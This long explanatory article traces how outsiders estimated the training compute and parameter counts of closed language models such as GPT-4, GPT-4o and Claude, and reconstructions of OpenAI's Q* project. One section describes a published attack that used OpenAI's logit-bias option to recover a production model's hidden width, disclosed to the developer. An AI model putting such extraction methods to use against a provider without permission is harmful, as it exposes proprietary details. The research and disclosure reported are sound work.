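The last step was to convert the predicted error into a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. McAleese fitted a straight line through the results of five earlier models and extended it to a predicted error of 1.87, which gave a score of 78.9%, later revised to 79.4%. This was the weakest step, because the earlier models' scores did not closely follow their predicted error. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher had almost the same predicted error, 2.00 and 1.99, but GPT-3 scored 43.9% and Gopher 60.0%. The drop in predicted error from Gopher to Google's PaLM was much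 larger, but the score rose by only nine points.

GPT-4 scored 86.4%, seven points above McAleese's forecast. McAleese divided the seven points by 86.4 and reported an error of 8.1%. A reader objected that this made the forecast look more accurate than it was, because GPT-4 got 13.6% of the questions wrong and McAleese had expected 20.6%, about one and a half times as many. The objection is sound, because a score near 100% leaves little room for a large percentage error. A forecast of 91% for a model that scored 99% would also be off by about 8%, even though it predicted nine times as many mistakes as the model made.

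McAleese's forecasts of the inputs were less accurate. Epoch AI later used GPT-4's training hardware and duration to estimate its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3.7 times McAleese's forecast. OpenAI probably used more chips than McAleese's maximum of 15,000, and it finished training in August 2022, after what McAleese estimated was four to seven months. McAleese also wrongly expected a text-only model, based on Altman's reported remarks. The forecast that GPT-4 would accept 8,192 tokens at once was right for one version, but another version accepted 32,768.

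The mistaken compute estimate may explain most of the gap between the predicted and actual test scores. If the forecast had started from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and increased parameters and data in equal proportion, Chinchilla's formula would have given an error of 1.84, which McAleese's line would have converted to a score of about 86%, close to the actual one. That match is partly luck. The line was fitted to only five points and, if extended, would soon predict scores above 100%. The formula also describes dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and GPT-4 probably isn't dense. Still, a fourfold mistake about compute changed the predicted score by only seven points.

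### A good answer from doubtful numbers

When GPT-4 came out, a commenter on an online forum made a simpler estimate from a bank's report that OpenAI had 25,000 A100s. Each can perform about 300 trillion operations per second, and the commenter assumed 50% utilization for 90 days:

25,000 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 1.4 times Epoch AI's later estimate, but the inputs were less reliable than that closeness suggests. The commenter attributed the chip count to JP Morgan, but when someone asked for the source, the reply linked to a Morgan Stanley note. According to a comment on McAleese's forecast, that note put the number of chips then training GPT-5 at 25,000 and implied that OpenAI had used most of them for GPT-4. The person who wrote that comment used 17,500, the midpoint between 25,000 and the 10,000 chips in OpenAI's original cluster. The same calculation with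 17,500 chips gives 2.0 × 10²⁵, which is closer to Epoch AI's figure.

Another participant questioned the 90 days. OpenAI had made GPT-3.5, the previous model, available in March 2022, so it could have spent at least five months training GPT-4 before August. Five months would raise the estimate to 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The first commenter had also guessed that GPT-4 had 200–300 billion parameters and 3–5 trillion training tokens. Multiplying these together and by six gives at most 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the same person's estimate from the chips, so the two estimates could not both be right.

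### The leak of July 2023

GPT-4's parameter count first came from insiders. In March 2023 the news site Semafor, which had spoken to eight people familiar with OpenAI's history, reported that GPT-4 had one trillion parameters. On 10 July Patel and Wong (2023) published a much fuller account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They said they had gathered information from many sources, and they sold the detailed figures to subscribers. In the free part they said GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters and a sparse design, a category that includes mixture of experts. Patel had outlined the architecture that January, seven weeks before GPT-4's release, so he did not infer this part of the account from the finished product.

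Patel and Wong also argued from GPT-4's speed and price that it must be sparse, using only some of its parameters for each token. To produce a token, a chip has to read every parameter in use from its memory. Keeping up with a fast reader takes about 33 tokens per second. At two bytes per parameter, a dense model with a trillion parameters would have to read about 67 terabytes per second, more than a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could manage. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older A100s, for only $0.06 per 1,000 tokens.

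That conclusion follows only if the model had over a trillion parameters, which they knew from their sources. A dense model of 200 billion parameters could also have been fast and cheap. The speed and price therefore support the claim that GPT-4 was sparse, given its size, but are not independent evidence of that size.

An outsider can work out the training compute from either the chips or the model. On the hardware side, Epoch AI's figure fits 25,000 A100s, each with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, running for 90 days at 35% utilization:

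25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A sparse model with 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens would need almost the same amount:

6 × 2.8 × 10¹¹ × 1.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Other combinations of active parameters and training tokens match just as well. LifeArchitect, a website that tracks language models, estimates in *GPT-4* that OpenAI used 16 trillion tokens, in which case 220 billion active parameters would be enough. The agreement between the two sums therefore cannot establish how many parameters were active or how much text the model processed.

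Agreement between the two compute estimates is even weaker confirmation when their inputs come from one account. Patel and Wong gave their subscribers the parameter count, the token count and the training infrastructure together. If the parameter and token counts imply the same compute as the infrastructure, the numbers are unlikely to be careless inventions or to contain a misheard digit. But an insider who knew the chip count could have guessed a token count to fit, and a journalist could have filled a gap the same way. Agreement would be stronger confirmation if, for example, the chip count came from Microsoft's purchasing records and the token count from someone who had prepared the data. Patel and Wong's sources were anonymous, so readers could not tell whether any of the numbers had separate origins.

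Later estimates have often reused the same material. LifeArchitect gives GPT-4 1.76 trillion parameters but cites Semafor's report of one trillion as support. It also calls the model 5.7 times the size of GPT-3, which fits one trillion parameters, while 1.76 trillion would make it ten times the size. The ratio is probably left over from an earlier version of the estimate. Someone who found the two parameter counts in different places might mistake them for independent estimates that roughly agreed.

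### What OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia have confirmed

OpenAI disclosed much about GPT-4's behaviour, including its test scores and the length of text it accepts, and said when training had finished. Its technical report omitted the parameter count, the number of training tokens and the training compute. Microsoft had announced in May 2020 that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs. This gave outsiders a useful starting point, but OpenAI's cluster grew before GPT-4 and the announcement did not describe GPT-4's training run.

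The nearest thing to official confirmation came from Nvidia. In a speech in March 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "the state-of-the-art OpenAI model" had approximately 1.8 trillion parameters and took 30 to 50 billion quadrillion (3–5 × 10²⁵) operations to train. He later said that training a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters had "apparently" taken three to five months on 25,000 chips of the A100's generation. Both remarks are in the transcript *NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*.

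Huang did not say that the model was GPT-4. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024) reported, as though he had said so, that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* gave the same compute figure but said only that it was for a model with trillions of parameters. AIwire very likely identified the model correctly, since GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model at the time, but the identification is a reporter's inference.

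At 30–50% utilization, 25,000 A100s would perform between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three to five months, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate. Huang instead reached his total by multiplying parameters by "several trillion" tokens. That total would imply roughly 3–5 trillion tokens if all 1.8 trillion parameters were active, but 18–30 trillion in a sparse model with 280 billion active parameters. He therefore seems to have treated the model as dense, contrary to Patel and Wong's account, though his total is plausible.

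It isn't clear how far Huang's remarks count as separate evidence. Nvidia made the chips, so he could have learned the numbers from its customers. But he spoke eight months after Patel and Wong's article, and his word "apparently" suggests he was repeating what he had heard. If he took the figures from the press, his remarks show only that he was willing to repeat them in public.

| Estimate of GPT-4's training compute | Main basis | FLOP | Compared with Epoch AI |
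|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, February 2023 | Assumed ranges for chips and months | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 times lower |
| Forum comment, March 2023 | A bank's chip count | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 times higher |
| Huang, March 2024 | Parameters and tokens | 3–5 × 10²⁵ | 1.4–2.4 times higher |
| Epoch AI | Training hardware and duration | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | – |

Epoch AI's figure is itself an estimate, which Epoch grades as low precision, so the ratios in the last column do not measure the true errors.

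Court records might one day reveal GPT-4's size. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Altman, and the trial, which began in April 2026, made many internal documents public. The first 25 exhibits in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) deal mainly with OpenAI's founding, funding and control. They date from 2015 to early 2018, before OpenAI released the first GPT, so they could not have revealed GPT-4's size. They also do not show whether the rest of the trial record contains it. Researchers still had no official figures in February 2026, when Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) wrote in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that they knew of no source for the parameters and training data of large closed models except LifeArchitect's estimates.

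### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Outsiders agree much less about the models that followed. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI lists 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure it seems to have inferred from test scores. Mertens and colleagues use about 4 × 10²⁷ (10^27.6), which is 62 times as much. Epoch AI has observed that OpenAI's training compute used to grow about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. At that rate, GPT-4.5, as half a generation, would have used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is between the other two figures.

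Some of the gap may come from how researchers count parameters. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as six times parameters times tokens, which works for a sparse model only if they count just the active parameters. Applying the formula to all 1.76 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens that LifeArchitect gives for GPT-4 would produce 1.7 × 10²⁶, eight times Epoch AI's estimate. The same mistake could inflate the figure for GPT-4.5, although an eightfold error would not explain a 62-fold difference.

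GPT-5 broke the rule that a better model from the same company uses more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that it had very likely used less than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. The paper's explanation starts from the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. In post-training, the developer teaches it to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. Until recently, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

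Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more compute in post-training, by teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could cut pre-training compute about tenfold without any loss of performance. For example, it compares a model like GPT-4.5, with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, to an equally good model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, which would cost about a ninth as much. The saving depends on the test, and Epoch AI had little data for its estimate.

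OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training a large model requires many slow experiments and a lot of specially prepared data. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore probably did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. This is a reasonable account of the company's incentives, but it is another outside inference, and there is no figure from OpenAI to check it against.

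The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5. An outsider who tracked OpenAI's chips and spending would have seen rapid growth and could easily have concluded that its next model would come from a larger training run.

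Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Developers had been increasing post-training compute so fast that it would soon make up much of the total, and further growth would then require larger runs overall. The reasoning is sound if better models continue to need larger runs, but a shortage of good training data could prevent such runs. The meaning of "training compute" is also open to dispute. If a small model learns from examples generated by a large one, an analyst has to decide whether to count the large model's training as well.

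In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought had been trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It graded ten of them "speculative" and gave no compute estimate for eight of those, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o1 and o3. It included o1 and o3 because they were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and OpenAI had plenty of chips. It included GPT-4.1 because OpenAI had the hardware and the model outperformed GPT-4.5. The second reason looks weaker after GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 with less compute. The threshold is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so the classification may well be right. But outsiders had once been able to estimate GPT-4's compute to within a factor of about two, and they could now say only that its successors had passed a fairly low threshold.

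### How well compute predicts capability

Mertens and colleagues tested how much of a model's performance its training compute explains. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test that McAleese had used. Their equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = b + 0.79 log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

where y is the share of questions a model gets right, adjusted for guessing, C is training compute and b is a constant. The next two terms allow for progress shared across the industry and for each developer's own methods, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is whatever else makes one model better than another. According to this equation, ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2 and would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

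Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores and developers' methods for about 14%, while almost half was unexplained. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th, even after the researchers adjusted for developer and date. According to the equation, that difference would separate a score of 35% from one of 65%, and an outsider who knew a model's compute exactly still couldn't say which of those scores was more likely.

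Mertens and colleagues found compute far more important at the frontier, where they attribute 80–90% of performance to it. They compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The adjusted score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 on the equation's logarithmic scale. They attribute a gain of 2.9 to compute, which is more than the total gain, and conclude that GPT-4.5 was inefficient compared with OpenAI's other models.

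This result depends on LifeArchitect's estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which is 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2. Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ would make it only about 80 times. If the 0.79 stayed the same, compute would then explain a gain of 1.5, about 60% of the total, and GPT-4.5 would no longer appear inefficient. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that LifeArchitect's numbers are very uncertain, but Epoch AI's figure seems to come from test scores, which would make the reasoning circular.

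The researchers repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates, and compute was still the largest source of progress among the best remaining models. This check supports their general finding but leaves out the large closed models that outsiders most want to understand. The researchers also excluded ten reasoning models because no data was available to them on the compute those models use while answering. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though training compute was still the main factor.

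## Sizes of closed models measured through their public interfaces, 2021 to 2026

Outsiders can also estimate a closed model's size without leaks or chip counts, by studying its answers. Developers sell access to their models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send text to a model and receive its output. Researchers have estimated parameter counts from test scores, output probabilities, price and speed, and how much a model has memorised. Developers have confirmed results from only the first two methods.

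### Test scores and the GPT-3 products

OpenAI at first sold GPT-3 in four versions, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, without saying how large they were. But in its paper on GPT-3, OpenAI had reported test scores for eight models, ranging from about 125 million to 175 billion parameters. In 2021 Leo Gao, of the open research group EleutherAI, ran the four products on some of the same tests and looked for the closest match among the published scores. In one test, HellaSwag, a model has to choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

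| Product | HellaSwag score | Closest model in the GPT-3 paper | Size OpenAI later listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 43.4% | 350 million parameters (43.6%) | Not given |
| Babbage | 54.5% | 1.3 billion (54.7%) | 1 billion |
| Curie | 68.5% | 6.7 billion (67.4%) | 6.7 billion |
| Davinci | 78.1% | 175 billion (78.9%) | 175 billion |

The last column comes from *GPT is something really wide*, an online guide to OpenAI's models, which notes that the company's documentation left out Ada. Gao's estimates for Curie and Davinci were exact. The estimate for Babbage was off by a factor of 1.3 at most, possibly because OpenAI rounded its figure.

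Using several tests helped, because some tests could not distinguish between the smaller models. On WinoGrande, which tests common-sense reasoning about pronouns, the two smallest GPT-3 models scored 52.0% and 52.1%. Conditions were unusually favorable for the method, because the models in the paper came from the same company and differed mainly in size.

### Width from output probabilities

A more exact method uses the last step of a language model's calculation. The model turns the text it has read into a list of numbers, and the length of this list is the model's width. Its final layer combines these numbers, using fixed weights, into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width (GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the first Llama models from Meta had widths of 4,096 to 8,192), so the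 scores cannot vary independently.

A toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three words. For each prompt it computes a list of two numbers, (a, b), and its final layer scores "cat" as a, "dog" as b and "fish" as a + b. One prompt gives the scores (2, 1, 3) and another gives (1, 3, 4). A third gives (3, 4, 7), which is the sum of the first two. Every later output will be a combination of the first two, because all outputs lie on one plane. The rank of a set of outputs is the size of the largest group in which none is a combination of the others. Here the rank stops rising at 2, which is the width. An outsider who can see only the scores can find the width of a real model by collecting outputs until the rank stops rising.

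Two teams published this idea independently in March 2024: Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Both had to get around a restriction. OpenAI's API showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to block a word. A large bias could push any four tokens into the top five beside the model's own first choice, R. For each of the four, the difference between its original score and that of R was

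z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

where z is a score before any bias, y is the logarithm of the probability that the API reported and B is the bias. If B is 40 and the API reports −0.1 for the token and −35.1 for R, the token's original score was 5 below R's. By repeating this with other tokens, an outsider could recover as many scores as the calculation needed.

Computers round their numbers, so a real output is never an exact combination of others. Both teams therefore looked for the point at which adding another dimension explained almost nothing more. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open-weight models, they came within 1 of the true width for five. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, they measured 757 rather than the official 768, and found that the model used only 757 dimensions.

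They then measured the widths of five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right but asked the team not to publish the widths of the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other three were 1,024 for Ada, 2,048 for Babbage and 1,536 for a later model called babbage-002. The measurement cost about $1 for Ada and about $800 for the more expensive version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results also support Gao's estimates, including the one for Ada that OpenAI's documentation had not covered, because the GPT-3 paper gives a width of 1,024 for the model with 350 million parameters and 2,048 for the one with 1.3 billion.

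Finlayson and colleagues did publish an estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but with more guesswork. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the apparent width. About 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference. But developers don't always choose powers of two. The width of babbage-002 is 1,536, and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo could be 4,608, a multiple of 512 within the measured range.

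Converting width to parameters adds uncertainty, since models of the same width can have different numbers of layers. Finlayson and colleagues reasoned that most known models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, so GPT-3.5 Turbo probably had about 7 billion active parameters. If it was a mixture-of-experts model, its total could have been much higher. OpenAI has not confirmed the width or the parameter count.

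OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them, making the attack harder or more expensive. Hiding the probabilities does not fully prevent the attack, because an outsider can adjust the bias until the model's first choice changes and work out the scores from that. Removing the bias option would stop both teams' methods, but customers use it for legitimate purposes. Carlini and colleagues also showed that a developer could make a model look wider than it is by adding random numbers to its last layer, so even a precise measurement could be wrong. In their example, the smallest GPT-2 appeared to have a width of 1,024.

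### Price and speed

Larger models generally cost more to run and produce text more slowly, so a developer's prices and speeds offer another clue to a model's size. In December 2024, Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, used them to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters (*Frontier language models have become much smaller*).

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Speed for one user |
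|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | Not given |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | At most about 55 tokens per second |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | $10 | 100–150 tokens per second |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | About 60 tokens per second |

Erdil started from GPT-4's leaked size of 1.8 trillion parameters and used Epoch AI's model of serving costs to calculate how quickly and cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips could run smaller versions of it. He assumed an hour on one chip cost $3. A version one-eighth the size of GPT-4 best matched GPT-4o's speed and price, so he estimated that GPT-4o had roughly 200 billion parameters. Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Any error in the leaked figure would add to that.

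Profit margins are one reason for the uncertainty. At $10 per million tokens, a chip that costs $3 an hour has to produce 300,000 tokens an hour, or about 83 per second across all users, to break even. If half the price is profit, the same chip must be producing about 167 per second. An outsider who assumed no profit would think the model cost twice as much to run as it did, and would probably overestimate its size too.

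Margins matter even more in Erdil's estimate of about 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He noted that a very efficient operator might be able to serve the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without losing money, so his conclusion that Sonnet was much smaller than GPT-4 depended largely on assuming that Anthropic charged well above cost. He had some other evidence, since Sonnet slowed down little on very long texts.

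A model's speed depends on its hardware, but not on the developer's profit margin. A developer can make a model faster without reducing its number of parameters, either by moving it to chips with faster memory or by storing each parameter in one byte instead of two. Serving more customers at once on the same chips lowers the cost of each token but makes every customer wait longer. Someone who compared a new model on new chips with an old model on old chips would probably mistake some of the hardware's speedup for a reduction in model size.

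### Counting what a model knows

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated the size of closed models from their knowledge of obscure facts. A model can't deduce the year an obscure museum opened, so it has to store such facts in its parameters. The estimates rely on earlier research suggesting that each parameter can hold roughly 2 to 4 bits of this kind of knowledge. Li published the first version in April 2026 and later revised it.

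Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, many of them about the founding dates of institutions or the work of little-known computer scientists. After removing 89 defective or ambiguous questions, Li compared the scores of 93 open-weight models with their known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The relationship was close to

score = constant + 15.9 × log₁₀ N

where the score is in percentage points and N is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters therefore add about 16 points. Total parameters predicted the scores of mixture-of-experts models better than active ones did, as one would expect if the facts are spread across the whole network.

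To test the method, Li left out each open-weight model in turn and estimated its size from the others. Half the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and the 90% band extended a factor of 3.2 in either direction. But the method estimated Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout at 18 billion instead of 109 billion.

Li's estimates for closed models included 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. The range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, which may still be too narrow because Li had very few open-weight models of a trillion parameters or more to calibrate against. The largest of these was a third of the size estimated for GPT-5.5.

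Li's scoring treats a refusal as ignorance, which can greatly distort the estimates because the formula turns a five-point difference in score into a twofold difference in size. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, which would make the newer model about 22 times smaller. But the newer model declined to answer 85% of the questions at the fifth level of difficulty, compared with 15% for the older one. Li therefore regards the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

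Reasoning before answering can also shift the score. DeepSeek's V4 Pro gained 17.3 points when Li let it reason first, which would correspond to a twelvefold increase in size. That was the largest gain among 30 comparisons, and the average was 2.3 points. Li thinks reasoning helps a model retrieve facts but does not add new ones.

The estimates also depended on how Li scored wrong answers. The first version deducted points for them, and two outside reviewers found that its code did not match the scoring rules in the paper. Li then dropped the penalty and tried a range of alternatives. The fit to the open-weight models hardly changed with the penalty, so it could not show which estimates for closed models were right, even though those estimates changed by a factor of two to three, depending on the developer.

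### Famous books and lower bounds

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) tested models on texts that almost every model must have seen many times, rather than on obscure facts. The 37 texts included *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. Nikolić gave each model fragments of 4 to 24 tokens and asked for the next word. Larger models guessed correctly more often. A full test took 123,000 prompts per model, because Nikolić used many fragments and five wordings of the request.

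Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 open-weight dense models. When he left out each model in turn, the estimate of its size was within a factor of two of the true size. He therefore halved the estimate for a new model to get one lower bound. He took the size of the largest dense model that the new one clearly beat as a second lower bound, and used the higher of the two as the final result.

This gave valid lower bounds for all 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models he tested, but the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. The bound closest to the true size was for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion parameters. The method's direct estimate was 302 billion, too high to be a lower bound until it was halved to 151 billion. The 16 successes don't rule out failures on other models, since a method that failed for one model in six would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 16 tests.

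Nikolić then applied the method to 21 closed models. The highest lower bound was 433 billion parameters, for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all had a lower bound of 111 billion, and Nikolić concluded that OpenAI had probably improved its models without making them larger. Lower bounds cannot show this, since four of the open-weight models also had a bound of 111 billion and their true sizes ranged from 397 billion to a trillion.

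### Comparing the estimates

Several closed models appear in more than one of these studies. The sizes in Li's column for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 come from applying Li's curve to their scores.

| Model | Erdil, from price and speed | Li, from stored facts | Nikolić, from famous texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | About 250 billion | At least 9 billion |
| GPT-4o | About 200 billion | About 390 billion | At least 111 billion |
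| GPT-4.1 | – | 2.2 trillion | At least 111 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | About 50 billion | At least 405 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.6 trillion | At least 433 billion |

The results for GPT-4o are compatible. Li's figure is about twice Erdil's, which is within both margins of error, and both figures are above Nikolić's bound. The agreement gives the results some support because price and memory are different kinds of evidence, whereas the estimates of GPT-4's size seem to repeat one leak.

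The two memory tests disagree sharply on Claude Sonnet 4, probably because of the refusals. A model is unlikely to refuse to continue *Alice in Wonderland*, so refusals are less of a problem for Nikolić's test. His bound supports Li's suspicion that Sonnet 4 could have answered far more questions than it did.

GPT-4.1's size is harder to settle. If Nikolić's bound for it were as loose as his loosest bound for an open-weight model, GPT-4.1 would have about a trillion parameters. That is within Li's band but less than half of Li's central estimate. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Li's estimate of 250 billion parameters could be consistent with Finlayson and colleagues' 7 billion active parameters only if the model used a very small part of its network at a time, or if the teams tested quite different versions.

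No developer has confirmed any figure in this table. The confirmed results are the three GPT-3 sizes that OpenAI listed and the five widths that it checked for Carlini and colleagues. These all concern older models, and a width is not a parameter count. Li's and Nikolić's methods, like Epoch AI's compute estimates from test scores, have passed tests only on open-weight models, which may be less cautious than closed ones. Erdil's estimates have not been tested even on open-weight models.

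### Why size says little about capability

Even a confirmed parameter count would be a poor measure of what a model can do. By the end of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored higher overall on a collection of tests than the original GPT-4, which was about 26 times as large if the leak was right. Erdil gives several reasons why developers had started to build smaller models. Once millions of people use a model, running it costs more than training it, so developers can save money by training a small model on more text than would otherwise be efficient. They can also use a large model to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. And long reasoning before each answer is more practical with a small, fast model.

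In Li's data, open-weight models of a given size improved by about two percentage points a month, or about 24 a year, on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Gao's method would therefore overestimate the size of a new closed model if someone compared it with open-weight models from a year earlier. Size explained only about half of the variation in GPQA Diamond scores, but 90% of the variation in the same models' scores on Li's factual questions.

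By contrast, Li found no clear improvement over time in how well models of the same size recalled obscure facts. A parameter count therefore still gives some indication of how much a model can remember, but much less of how well it reasons. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 for harder problems, on which they spend more computation before answering. These versions scored only about one point higher on Li's questions than the standard ones, and an outsider who measured only their size could easily miss the difference.

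## OpenAI's Q* and the reasoning model o1, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Since November 2023, when the press reported a secret project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), outsiders had been trying to work out what the company was building. From OpenAI's papers, its hiring and a few leaks, they correctly guessed the direction of the research, but most expected a more complicated method than the one OpenAI seems to have used.

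### The letter and the leak

According to Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), several OpenAI researchers wrote to the board before it dismissed Sam Altman, warning of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Two people told Reuters about the letter, but only one person described what Q* could do, saying that it solved certain math problems at a grade-school level when given vast computing resources. Its perfect or near-perfect results had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters had not seen the letter, could not verify Q*'s abilities, and got no reply from the staff who had supposedly written the letter.

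Other reports soon cast doubt on the letter. 9to5Mac quoted a source of The Verge who said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people familiar with the board's thinking who also doubted that the letter existed. The two outlets' sources may overlap, and anyone close to the board had a reason to deny that it had ignored a warning. But Gerut's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reports that a law firm's review the following March also attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust.

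The evidence that the project existed was better. The Information had published its own report that the model could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before. When an interviewer asked Altman about Q* in early 2024, he didn't deny that it existed. He said of better reasoning, "We haven't cracked the code yet", according to Futurism's *Star F\*ckers*.

### Reconstructions from a name, two papers and a new employee

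Many outsiders began with the name. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Q(s, a) stands for the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s, and Q* is that value if it makes the best choice at every later step. In the simplest case

Q*(s, a) = r + max Q*(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The star also suggested A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route. A* always extends the partial route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. Lambert (2023), in _The Q* hypothesis_, an article he published two days after the leak, thought that the name linked the two ideas. Q-values would estimate how promising each partial solution was, and a search would decide which to continue.

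OpenAI's published research on mathematics gave outsiders more evidence. Understanding AI's _The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project_ describes a 2021 paper in which a language model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a second model, called a verifier, picked the best. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a single model with 30 times as many parameters. In May 2023 OpenAI reported better results from a verifier that judged each step of a solution instead of only the outcome. A system using this verifier solved 78% of a sample from MATH, a set of difficult problems. The company had paid people to label 800,000 steps.

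Lambert guessed that OpenAI had replaced these people with AI, which would explain the "vast computing resources". He thought one model would explore a tree of possible next steps, a second would score each step, and the first would learn from the scored data. Understanding AI inferred a similar design by comparing OpenAI's model and verifier with AlphaGo's move-picking and position-scoring networks.

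OpenAI's hiring seemed to support the comparison. Noam Brown, who had developed the first program to play poker at a superhuman level, joined in mid-2023 and announced that he would try to make the methods from his game research "truly general". Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, Brown's previous employer, thought Q* was probably OpenAI's attempt at planning and that the company had hired Brown for that purpose. DeepMind's earlier hiring of Go programmers had been a similar clue.

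_Q* – Clues to the Puzzle?_, a video made soon after the leak, put more weight on OpenAI's existing staff. Its maker found an old post in which Altman credited the step-by-step research to a team called MathGen. Reuters had reported that OpenAI had merged a team of that name into a new group working on reasoning. The video also passed on another guess about the star, that it might refer to STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a technique in which a model writes many solutions, keeps those that reach the right answer and trains on them. The maker called this part of the theory tenuous.

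The video's main conclusion was that OpenAI was giving models more computation while they answered. This was only partly an inference from public evidence, because The Information had already reported that an OpenAI team was experimenting with "test-time computation". The video used the company's papers to explain what the phrase meant.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

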